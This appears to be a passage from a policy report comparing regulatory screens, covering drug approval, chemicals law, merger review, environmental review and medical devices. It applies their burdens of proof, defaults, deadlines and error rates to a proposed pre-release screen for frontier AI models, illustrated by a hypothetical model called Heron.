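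Firms with the best private information and early results tend to submit first, while others test again or give up. The prospect of rejection deters firms from submitting the worst products. Firms still submit products just below the standard, and the regulator can't reliably distinguish these from products just above it, so it wrongly approves some and wrongly rejects others.

Withdrawals can be common. Companies submitted to the FDA only 2,789 (16.7%) of the 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials and for which Carpenter and Ting had reliable records. The rest were abandoned or still unfinished, and many presumably didn't work, so these figures don't measure how many good drugs the approval process discouraged. But with so many drugs never submitted, judging a regulator only by the products it receives can be misleading.

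Suppose the developer's burden leads companies not to submit 20 of the 90 safe models with inconclusive files. Those 20 useful models would never reach the public, which is worse than a delay. Yet the screen's record would seem to improve, because it would refer 89 models instead of 109 and have fewer false positives. If the developers of 2 dangerous models also decided not to submit them, those releases would certainly not happen, whereas full review would have had only an 80% chance of stopping each one. Kaplow makes the same point about drug approval, which discourages companies from developing dangerous drugs as well as beneficial ones.

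An easy screen can have the opposite effect, because a company that expects that the regulator won't be able to prove danger may submit a doubtful model it would otherwise have kept for more testing. If companies submitted 5 more dangerous models with inconclusive files for this reason, a screen that puts the burden on the regulator would miss 11 instead of 6. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects a referral can also stay out. Sexton objects to the current American arrangement partly because developers can walk away at any time.

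In Carpenter and Ting's model, making submission expensive can lead the regulator to let more bad products through. The regulator may take a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of confidence and approve more readily. Raising the quality standard reduces these mistakes. This is a reason for an AI screen to demand strong evidence but keep the paperwork simple.

The data give this some support. After a 1992 law sped up drug approvals, the FDA seems to have approved fewer bad drugs, judging by how many approved drugs failed to enter five or more other developed markets. Carpenter and Ting argue that faster decisions made submitting a drug cheaper overall, despite the fee. But the result was not statistically significant when they counted drugs later withdrawn abroad, and they acknowledge that better technology for spotting hazards might explain the decline.

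Their model also predicts that a regulator will wrongly approve more products from large firms than from small ones when testing has been short. A large firm can afford more tests, so submitting early looks like a sign of confidence, and the regulator may trust it too much. After long testing, the model predicts fewer wrongful approvals for large firms than for small ones. The evidence for this second prediction is fairly consistent, but the evidence for the first is weak, since the only clearly positive result came from a sample of 18 drugs.

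Unlike the firm in Carpenter and Ting's model, AI developers can test in private. But frontier developers are usually large companies that can test cheaply and want to release quickly. If Carpenter and Ting are right, a regulator should be careful about treating an early, confident submission from a well-known developer as evidence that its model is safe.

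## What happened when chemicals and medicines law moved the burden

Congress has twice changed the law so that a new product is held, rather than released, when its regulator has not reached a decision. It did this for medicines in 1962 and for industrial chemicals in 2016. There are good records of how many products the regulators then restricted or delayed, and of how many fewer new products companies brought forward.

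Congress rewrote other rules at the same time as each change, so the effect of moving the burden is hard to isolate. The records also contain much less information about false negatives, because nobody counted the dangerous products that got through before or after the changes.

### New chemicals before 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing, the company could start. It had to submit any safety test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests.

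The EPA estimated that most companies' notices included no test data and only about 15% included health or safety data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had good reason not to run them.

Before the EPA could require tests for a chemical, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and substantial amounts might reach people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. The agency required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

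The EPA could also propose an order restricting production of a new chemical until the company supplied data, if the agency had too little information for a reasoned evaluation and the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. This was a low standard, close to "serious doubts". But the agency still needed some reason to suspect the chemical, and a lack of data was not enough.

The EPA usually found its reasons with computer models that compare a new chemical's molecular structure with those of chemicals already tested. It screened every notice this way and sent only about 20% to full review. In a 2001 study of polymers by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the models predicted toxicity to trout very well but were wrong about algae growth in about a quarter of cases. EPA officials believed that the models produced more false positives than false negatives, though they based this on limited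 validation studies. Nobody systematically tested the roughly 80% of chemicals that the screen let through.

The EPA also relied on each company's forecast of how much of a chemical it would make and how the chemical would be used. After the review, the company could usually increase production or sell the chemical for new uses without telling the agency. An AI screen would have the same weakness if a developer could get clearance to offer a model through an API and then publish the weights.

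Even so, by the time GAO reported, the EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. In over 1,600 of these cases, the company withdrew its notice. EPA officials said companies often gave up when the agency asked for tests, because they were not sure the chemical would sell well enough to cover the cost of testing. The old law therefore kept some chemicals off the market without anyone showing that they were dangerous.

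### An affirmative finding for every chemical

In June 2016 Congress amended the act so that a company can't start making a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding about its risk. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If the EPA finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that there is too little information to tell, it must issue an order restricting or prohibiting the chemical. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still can't make the chemical until the EPA has made its finding.

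When the evidence on a new chemical is inconclusive, EPA now issues an order, whereas it used to let the chemical onto the market. The table compares the last three full fiscal years under the old law with the first nine years under the new one. The figures come from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

| | Fiscal 2013 to 2015 | June 2016 to June 2025 |
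|---|---|---|
| Notices | 1,883 received | 2,299 completed |
| EPA orders restricting or barring a chemical | 98 (5%) | 1,039 (45%) |
| Withdrawals | 171 (9%), counting only those in the face of EPA action | 473 (21%), counting all |

The share of chemicals that went to market without an order also fell. Before 2016 the EPA dropped about 80% of notices from further review, and since then it has cleared only 34% without an order. The increase in control is smaller than these figures suggest, because the table leaves out 383 rules that the agency issued in fiscal 2013 to 2015. Those rules required a fresh notice before anyone put a particular chemical to a significant new use.

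Only 23 of the 1,039 orders kept a chemical off the market, and in 2024 an appeals court threw out nine of those. The other 1,016 orders allowed sales under conditions, such as protective measures for workers or tests once production reached a certain volume. A regulator could let Heron's developer offer the model through an API while requiring stronger safeguards. But the EPA's conditions bind companies that want to stay in business, while somebody trying to start an epidemic would ignore any terms of use.

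Results also varied widely under the same statute. Of the notices it completed, the EPA cleared two-thirds without an order in fiscal 2019 but only 14% in fiscal 2023. The drop is partly due to the agency's decision in 2021 to end a practice it had often used for some years, which was to clear a chemical for its intended use and rely on a separate rule to control other uses. The stricter approach has continued under a new president. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), from a law firm that advises chemical companies, counts only 13 "not likely" findings in roughly the first half of 2026.

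Dimitrios Karakitsos, who led the Senate committee's staff work on the 2016 law, told a House hearing in January 2026 that Congress had not meant to change the review of new chemicals. He said Congress based the wording on what it understood the EPA to be doing already, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). If he is right, merely requiring the agency to reach a finding on every file had a much larger effect than Congress intended.

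It is harder to say whether the change made people safer. Richard Engler, a chemist speaking for an industry coalition, testified that the EPA restricts even biodegradable substances that its own Safer Choice programme lists as safer ingredients, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the House hearing that the EPA has approved the "overwhelming" majority of new chemicals since 2016. These included more than 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, approved under an exemption for low-volume production. The EPA could be both restricting safe chemicals and approving harmful ones, and a count of its orders can't show how many prevented harm.

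Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct, because the EPA still has to justify restricting a chemical that is already in use. Its 1989 rule phasing out most uses of asbestos failed in an appeals court in 1991 for lack of "substantial evidence", as GAO later told Congress. In September 2026 the same court struck down the EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride after a ten-year process. The court held that the agency had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence, according to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026).

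### The queue, and the notices that stopped coming

The EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. On 1 July 2025 it had 436 notices under review. It had completed 216 in fiscal 2024, so the queue was about two years' work at that rate. The law allows 90 days for each review, or 180 if the agency has cause for an extension. Under the old system, the agency usually took only a few weeks to drop chemicals that did not worry it.

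The queue has not shortened much since. Including exemption applications, it stood at 540 in July 2025 and, according to Beveridge & Diamond, 571 in June 2026. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 full notices under review in late May 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 were over a year old. The council represents chemical manufacturers, and its totals vary slightly across the page, but the EPA's figures also imply long delays.

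A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait, because quick cases leave it and slow ones stay. Companies also account for some of the delay. In July 2025, 145 of the 436 notices were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. The EPA has also lost about a quarter of its staff in a year, according to March 2026 testimony by Michal Freedhoff, who ran its chemicals office under President Biden.

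Companies filed an average of 628 chemical notices a year with the EPA in fiscal 2013 to 2015 and 176 a year in fiscal 2022 to 2024, a fall of 72%. Some of the missing notices might have been speculative, since companies have often notified the EPA of chemicals they never made. But the number of chemicals they began making fell almost as much, from an average of 355 a year to 109. Some of that decline must reflect chemicals stuck in the queue.

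The timing suggests that the new burden did not cause the whole fall, though industry witnesses more or less say it did. The largest single-year drop came in fiscal 2019, when notices fell from 371 to 178. At the start of that year, the EPA raised its standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000. Some companies have also moved to the exemption for small quantities, which has a 30-day review. Exemptions made up about two-fifths of all submissions in fiscal 2015 and more than half in fiscal 2024.

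The decline fits Carpenter and Ting's argument that companies submit fewer products to the regulator when submission costs more, but the figures don't show whether the chemicals that weren't submitted were safe or dangerous.

In early 2026, Republicans on House and Senate committees released draft bills to speed up the reviews. The House draft would require the EPA to assign a health risk assessor within 10 days, meet the company within 30 days and explain any missed deadline. It would also limit the review to uses the company had identified, whereas the EPA now also considers other uses it can reasonably foresee. Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) explains that the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals, while the House draft would revise much of the act.

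The Senate draft would create a tiered system of approvals and exempt more chemicals from full review. It would also replace a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with one that it "is not likely to" present such a risk, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Freedhoff supported streamlining the review of chemicals that closely resemble others, but warned that the draft could stop the EPA from getting data it needs. Speeding up review for products that closely resemble reviewed ones is much like comparing a new AI model with one that has passed full review.

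Congress postponed these changes. In September it only extended the EPA's power to charge fees until 11 December 2026, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports. After the November elections, National Law Review's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) described a longer extension as still possible before the session ended, but larger amendments as unlikely. The EPA has had more success with administrative changes. EPA (2025) announced that it had completed risk assessments for 106 low-volume exemptions in two months.

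### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, deals more directly with missing safety data. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency by submitting a dossier of safety data, and may not sell it otherwise. The required data increase with the quantity, so a chemical sold by the thousand tonnes needs many more tests than one sold by the tonne.

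At registration in Europe, a company bears only a burden of production, meaning that it must submit data but does not have to prove safety, although the slogan "no data, no market" suggests that it does. The agency first checks that the dossier is complete, and the regulation expressly excludes data quality from that check. If the agency raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production, so the default is release.

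The quality of the evidence has been a problem. When the agency examined nearly 300 dossiers in 2018, it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters. It had mostly picked dossiers it suspected of having gaps, so the average was probably better. But German federal agencies reviewed dossiers for the chemicals made in the largest quantities and found clear deficiencies in about a third. Companies often skip a test by arguing that results for a similar chemical are good enough, and sometimes the argument is weak.

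The agency had to check only 5% of dossiers in each quantity band until 2020, when the EU raised the minimum to 20%. A company that submitted a poor dossier could therefore sell its chemical for a long time before anyone noticed. Heron's developer could get through a similar check by filling in every section of the form, even if its biology tests were badly designed. A completeness check at an AI screen would need someone expert enough to judge whether the main tests could have found the danger.

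REACH puts a heavier burden on companies for a short list of especially worrying substances. After a cut-off date, nobody may use one of these without an authorisation. To get one, an applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. For other chemicals, the authorities must make the case for a restriction.

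REACH is a poor test of what happens when the burden of proof moves for new products. Earlier EU law already required some data on new chemicals made in quantities as small as ten kilograms a year, and REACH relaxed the rules for many of them. It mainly added data requirements for tens of thousands of older chemicals that had never had any. REACH is better evidence that a regulator can get companies to produce files, and that it must then audit them.

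### How Frances Kelsey held thalidomide

American drug law made a similar change half a century before chemicals law did. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. The company that sold it had not tested it for safety, and no law required such tests. In response, the 1938 act required companies to file an application with safety tests before selling a new drug. The application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted, though the agency could extend this period to 180 days.

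The FDA could already refuse a drug application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe, provided that an official objected in time. It did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She and her colleagues thought the studies were too short, the evidence on how the body absorbed the drug was poor, and many of the clinical reports were little more than testimonials. Shortly before the 60-day review period ended, she told the company that its application was incomplete. The company sent more material, which started a new 60-day period, and she found the application still incomplete.

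In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. She asked the company for more evidence, including proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors about the delay. That November, doctors in Germany connected the drug to severe birth defects, and its German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962. By then thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

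Kelsey never had to show that thalidomide caused birth defects, and in 1960 she could not have done so. She used the company's burden of production to keep the drug from being released by default. This is a strong argument for starting the review clock at an AI screen only when the file is complete. That rule also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what "complete" means, since an official with worse judgement or a political motive could have held a good drug for just as long.

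The hold left a large gap, because the 1938 act hardly regulated trials. While Kelsey was examining the file, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients in what the company called an investigation. The FDA later identified 17 affected babies in the United States, though some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. An AI law that screened only public releases might leave a similar gap if a developer could first give a model to thousands of "trusted testers".

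### Peltzman's lost drugs

Congress responded in October 1962 with a law that ended automatic approval and required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as show that it was safe. The law also gave the agency control over trials.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relation between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He predicted about as many as before, so he attributed essentially the whole decline to the law. He also found little evidence that the law had kept patients from wasting money on ineffective drugs. He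 concluded that, on balance, the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious, and might have slowed the introduction of new drugs even if Congress had done nothing. The FDA argued that the drugs that disappeared were mostly minor variations on existing ones.

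Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these explanations in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which in those years did not adopt a similar requirement to prove that drugs worked. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American law made the decline considerably worse, but that much of the decline had other causes. Britain is not a perfect comparison, because after thalidomide it set up its own committee to review drug safety.

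Later evidence gives less support to Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs. The 1962 law also applied to drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA asked expert panels to review them. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. If the same share of the new drugs of 1951 to 1962 had been ineffective, that would be about 13 of the 41.5 introduced each year. Patients would have lost nothing without those 13, which would account for about half of the decline of about 25 a year that Peltzman reported. The other half would still be a serious loss. This estimate is rough because the 3,443 products included many that were not new active ingredients.

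Even a perfect estimate of the 1962 law's downsides would reveal little about the effect of holding drugs by default until they are approved. The law also required companies to prove that their drugs work, which takes large and expensive trials, whereas developers would not have to prove that their models are useful to pass an AI screen. The law was also not what stopped thalidomide, since Kelsey had already held it under the old law. The better argument for the change is that the public should not have to depend on a new employee noticing the gaps in a file before day 60.

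Peltzman's method is also poorly suited to rare disasters. An average over eight years can show that patients got fewer new drugs, but it reveals little about a catastrophe that might happen once in several decades. The risk of such a catastrophe is the main reason to screen frontier models.

### Thirty days for a trial, approval for a sale

Drug law now uses opposite defaults at two stages. A company that wants to test a new drug in people files its animal studies, manufacturing details and trial plan with the FDA. It may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". To sell the drug, the company needs explicit approval, and it has to keep waiting if the FDA misses its target date for a decision.

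At the trial stage, the company must give the FDA enough information to assess the risk to participants. The FDA can order a hold if the company doesn't, or if the risk would be unreasonable and significant. It must explain its reasons in writing. In fiscal 2013 it put about 9% of new applications for trials on hold. An agency with enough reviewers can therefore combine a low standard, a short deadline and a duty to give reasons without stopping most trials.

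The obvious parallel in AI is a limited preview followed by a general release. A developer could offer Heron to a few hundred vetted users 30 days after filing evidence, unless the regulator objected, but would need clearance before offering it to everyone. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 worked roughly this way, but without a deadline or published reasons.

However, the first stage of drug law only lets a company begin collecting evidence, and no new drug skips approval because its first trial looked reassuring. An AI screen is meant to let some models skip full review, so wrongly clearing a model matters more than wrongly allowing a trial. The drug rules are therefore a better precedent for releasing models in stages than for exempting them from review.

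Drug trials and limited model releases also put different people at risk. In a 2006 trial in London, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure. They had agreed to take part and were in a hospital, and doctors stopped the trial at once. A vetted user who misused Heron could harm people who had never heard of it. Vetting makes this less likely, but if the weights leaked even once, a limited release could not be reversed.

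Drug companies can usually meet the heavier burden at the second stage because a trial in patients measures most of what the FDA needs to know. Trials can miss rare side effects, but the agency eventually approves most of the applications it receives. Nobody can run an equivalent trial to find out whether Heron would help someone start an epidemic. If the law held Heron to the same standard as a new drug, it might never be released beyond its preview.

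## Screens in mergers, environmental review, medical devices and aircraft

Every new drug goes to full review, so drug law has nothing quite like the proposed AI screen. Regulators of mergers, building projects, medical devices and aircraft have to decide which cases need a long examination. They differ on who bears the burden of proof, and Boeing largely classified the 737 MAX itself.

### Mergers: thirty days to ask for more

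Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days. They may close the deal if neither agency acts in that time. If an agency wants to investigate further, it sends a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies must wait until both of them have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains that Congress created this system in 1976 because companies often merged before the agencies had studied the deal, and courts were reluctant to separate them afterwards. A release of model weights would be even harder for a regulator to undo.

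An agency can send a second request without a judge's permission and without showing that the merger would do harm. To stop the merger, though, it must go to court, where it bears the burden of persuasion.

In fiscal 2025 the agencies sent second requests in 41 of the 1,944 deals where the law allowed them to, or 2.1%. The yearly rate has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% since 2016. The agencies took action against 18 mergers in fiscal 2025, including two that the companies had not reported under the 1976 act. Some of these cases went to court, and in others the companies changed or abandoned the deal. A second request is clearly more than a formality, although the 18 actions and the 41 requests overlap only partly because investigations can run into the next year.

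The number of second requests seems to depend partly on agency staffing. Companies reported 1,637 deals in fiscal 2020 and 3,152 in fiscal 2022, but the share that drew a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.6%, so the agencies issued roughly 50 in each year. The extra deals may nearly all have been harmless, but it seems at least as likely that the agencies could not handle many more than 50 second requests. If so, some deals that would have had a second request in 2020 closed without one in 2022 under the same law.

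Referral subjects the companies to a long investigation. The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* found that significant American merger investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, counted from the announcement of the deal.

European Union law sets a lower standard for investigating a merger in depth than for prohibiting it. The European Commission opens a second phase of investigation if it has "serious doubts" about whether a merger is compatible with the common market. If it misses its deadline, the merger may go ahead. To prohibit a merger after the second phase, the Commission must show that harm to competition is more likely than not, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in a case about British mobile networks.

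According to its own statistics, the European Commission opened a second-phase investigation in 3 cases in 2024, when companies notified 392 mergers, and in 304 of 9,647 cases from 1990 to May 2025. Of the 249 mergers it decided after a second phase, it cleared 65 unconditionally, cleared 151 with conditions and prohibited 33. The unconditional clearances, about a quarter of these decisions, are the closest thing in the data to false positives, though it may have been reasonable to investigate some of those mergers further.

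Many doubtful mergers never reach the second phase because the companies offer to fix the problem first, usually by selling part of the business. The European Commission has cleared 361 mergers this way in the first phase, more than it has sent to the second. It also has a simplified procedure for deals that look harmless, which accounted for 88% of its merger decisions in 2025, according to its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026).

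An AI regulator could accept fixes at the screen too. Heron's developer might offer to block all questions about growing pathogens in return for clearance. But a new safeguard is harder to verify than the sale of a factory, because it may have a flaw that nobody finds in 30 days. A promise of safeguards would therefore be a weak reason to skip full review unless somebody had already tested them.

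### Missed mergers and young rivals

Mergers that the screen wrongly let through are hard even to identify. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue. The FTC investigated for several months and let the deal through, while the British regulator cleared it without opening a second-phase investigation. In 2020 the FTC sued to undo the purchase, and in November 2025 it lost because a judge found that Meta (formerly Facebook) did not currently hold a monopoly. Whether clearing the deal was a mistake is hard to tell, because nobody can observe what Instagram would have become on its own. If it was, only the British regulator made the mistake at the screen, since the FTC cleared the deal after a longer investigation.

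The economist John Kwoka collected studies of completed mergers and found that prices rose after most of them. Economists at the FTC replied that his sample was small and unrepresentative. Researchers tend to study mergers that already look suspicious, so the share followed by price increases does not measure how often the agencies make mistakes.

The evidence is better for mergers that never reach the screen. In 2001 the United States stopped requiring companies to report many deals worth less than $50 million. Thomas Wollmann found that mergers between competitors then became more common among the newly exempt deals than among larger ones. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, estimates that the buyer wanted to shut down a competing project in 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug-company acquisitions studied. These purchases clustered just below the reporting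 threshold. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of a computation threshold.

The EU has a related gap because it screens deals mainly by turnover, and a promising young company may have none. The Commission tried to close the gap by accepting referrals from national authorities that had no power to review the deals. The Court of Justice ended that practice in 2024, in a case about the purchase of GRAIL, a cancer-test maker, by the gene-sequencing company Illumina.

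Several proposals would go further and reverse the burden when a dominant firm buys a young rival. In 2019 a committee of scholars convened by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center suggested that dominant digital firms should have to show that such purchases would not harm competition. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, a 2021 bill in Congress, would have made the largest platforms prove by clear and convincing evidence that a company they wanted to buy was neither a competitor nor likely to become one. A House committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

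In 2019, a British panel led by the economist Jason Furman proposed a different change, under which the regulator would weigh the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. The regulator could then block a merger that would probably be harmless but might be very damaging. The calculation that a 1 in 500 chance of danger can justify referring a model uses the same reasoning. The British government later decided against lowering the standard for blocking these mergers.

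Opponents point out that investors often fund young companies hoping a large one will buy them, so making purchases harder could leave fewer rivals to protect. They also expect most purchases to be harmless. If 6% were harmful and full review caught every one, sending all purchases to full review would be worthwhile only if a harmful purchase did more than about 16 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. A presumption limited to dominant firms should be worthwhile at a lower ratio, because it would cover the purchases most likely to be harmful.

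### A "fair argument" in California

California has a much lower threshold for referring building projects to full review, and the public can enforce it in court. In 1972 Occidental Petroleum wanted to drill two test wells in Pacific Palisades, a coastal district of Los Angeles, near the foot of a bluff with a history of landslides. The city council voted eight to six to approve the drilling without an environmental impact report, the state's full review. Opponents sued. Their expert testified that a blowout might pollute the beach, and Occidental's geologist answered that there was no such danger "absent human or mechanical failure".

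The trial judge told the council to ask whether the project might have a "momentous or important effect of a permanent or long enduring nature". The council decided, by eight votes to seven, that it would not. In 1974 the California Supreme Court rejected the judge's test as far too high a barrier, by four votes to three, in *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*. It held that a city must prepare an environmental impact report whenever somebody can fairly argue from substantial evidence that a project may have a significant effect on the environment. Disagreement among experts about landslides or blowouts was a reason to prepare the report, because the report could replace speculation with facts.

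Inconclusive cases therefore go to full review. As courts now apply the test, a city can't avoid the report by pointing to stronger evidence on the other side. The opponents need real evidence, not speculation. The test is close to a "serious doubts" standard that requires a specific reason. Heron's test results would easily meet it, even if its developer had a good reply.

The test's low threshold, which covered a possible blowout, also covered the look of a housing development in *Pocket Protectors v. City of Sacramento* (2004). Sacramento's council had overruled its planning commission and approved the houses without a full report, reasoning that changes to the project would keep its effects insignificant. An appeals court found substantial evidence for a fair argument that the effects could still be significant, some of it from residents who objected to how the long rows of houses would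 look.

A low threshold need not mean that most projects get a full report, partly because the state exempts whole categories. A 2018 survey of California cities and counties by Janet Smith-Heimer and Jessica Hitchcock found that only about 6% of housing projects had one. But the ten largest cities took an average of about two and a half years to approve housing projects that needed a full report between 2004 and 2013, according to the state's Legislative Analyst. Those were probably also the largest and most disputed projects, so the report did not cause the whole delay.

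Some of the cost arises because neighbours, unions and business rivals can all sue, so a developer may protect itself by paying for a report that isn't strictly required. If only the regulator could refer an AI model, the same low threshold would probably lead to fewer referrals. If competitors could challenge a clearance in court, they would have a reason to do so whenever a rival was about to release a better model.

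In 2025 California's legislators kept the fair-argument test but applied it to fewer projects. A bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, would originally have let courts uphold a city's decision to skip the report if substantial evidence supported it. Opponents would then have lost many close cases. The legislature dropped that change and exempted most urban infill housing, along with projects such as health clinics and day-care centres. For housing that missed an exemption by a single condition, it limited the review to the effects of that condition.

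Full review in California does not decide whether a project goes ahead. Los Angeles eventually prepared a report on the Pacific Palisades wells and approved the drilling, but the city's voters banned it in 1988.

### Federal review and the Macondo well

Federal environmental law uses similar wording, and the California Supreme Court borrowed some of its reasoning from federal judges. But federal courts came to defer to the agency's decision on whether a full environmental impact statement is necessary, so a challenger must show that the decision to skip it was unreasonable. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agency wins and the project avoids full review.

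The White House Council on Environmental Quality has estimated that about 95% of federal reviews end quickly because the project falls into an excluded category. Fewer than 5% involve a short assessment, and fewer than 1% a full statement. The council also found that full statements from 2010 to 2018 took an average of four and a half years.

The full statement may not be the main cause of the wait. John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny studied about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and found that the fastest quarter of full statements took less time than the slowest quarter of short assessments. They blamed much of the delay on staff shortages, unstable budgets and slow answers from applicants. An AI regulator with the same problems could be slow even if it referred few models.

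The most serious known miss in environmental screening was BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, excluded BP's plan for the well from detailed environmental review. A year later the well blew out, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A full environmental impact statement might not have prevented the blowout, since the government had also judged a very large spill unlikely in its earlier studies of drilling in the region. But the exclusion removed one opportunity to ask whether BP could stop a deep-water blowout.

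The federal government has since made full review rarer and faster. A 2023 law gives agencies two years for a full statement and one year for a short assessment. If an agency misses the deadline, the project's sponsor may ask a court to set a schedule but still can't start building. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations and left each agency to write its own procedures. Congress also let sponsors pay a fee for a faster review that year. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review must cover. It is too early to know whether these changes will let more harmful projects through.

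### Medical devices that resemble older ones

A manufacturer of medical devices in the United States can avoid full approval through the 510(k) route by showing that its new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. This often requires only laboratory tests and a description of the device, but the manufacturer can't sell the device until the FDA agrees that it is equivalent. Full approval requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually takes a clinical trial.

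The manufacturer bears the burden of persuasion for both 510(k) clearance and full approval, but has much less to prove for clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counted 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017 and only 310 that it fully approved. A screen can evidently put the burden on the applicant and still send few products to full review.

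Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen made the best-known criticism of the 510(k) route in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011). They examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through full approval. They concluded that the process needed reform.

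The percentages don't show that the 510(k) route is more dangerous, because nearly all devices use it. If 99% of devices used it and every device was equally likely to be recalled, about 99% of recalls would involve 510(k) devices, not 71%. Comparing the routes requires dividing each route's recalls by its number of devices and allowing for how long the devices have been on sale.

Dubin and colleagues did this by following each device until the end of 2019. At any given time, a fully approved device was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first recall of the most serious kind. The table gives the estimated chances of recall within nine years.

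| | 510(k) clearance | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| A recall of the most serious kind | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The FDA reserves full approval for high-risk products such as pacemakers and watches those products more closely after approval, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that full approval makes devices more dangerous. To learn what full review achieves, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes, such as those just inside and just outside the high-risk class. Likewise, if AI models that had been through full review later caused more incidents than those the screen had cleared, the reason might be that the screen had correctly identified the more dangerous models.

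Recalls are also a crude measure of what screening misses. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 11.1% of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. One recall involved two lasers that lacked the required "DANGER" symbol on a label, and another involved about four million tissue expanders with a textured surface linked to a rare cancer, but each counts as one recalled device. Full review might have missed both the label error and the cancer, which takes years to appear.

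The FDA has cleared some high-risk devices without full approval. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that, of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices Zuckerman and colleagues counted, 13 belonged to the FDA's highest risk class, which is supposed to get full approval. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for devices in that class through the lighter 510(k) route. Congress meant this to be temporary when it set up the system in 1976, but the FDA took decades to end it.

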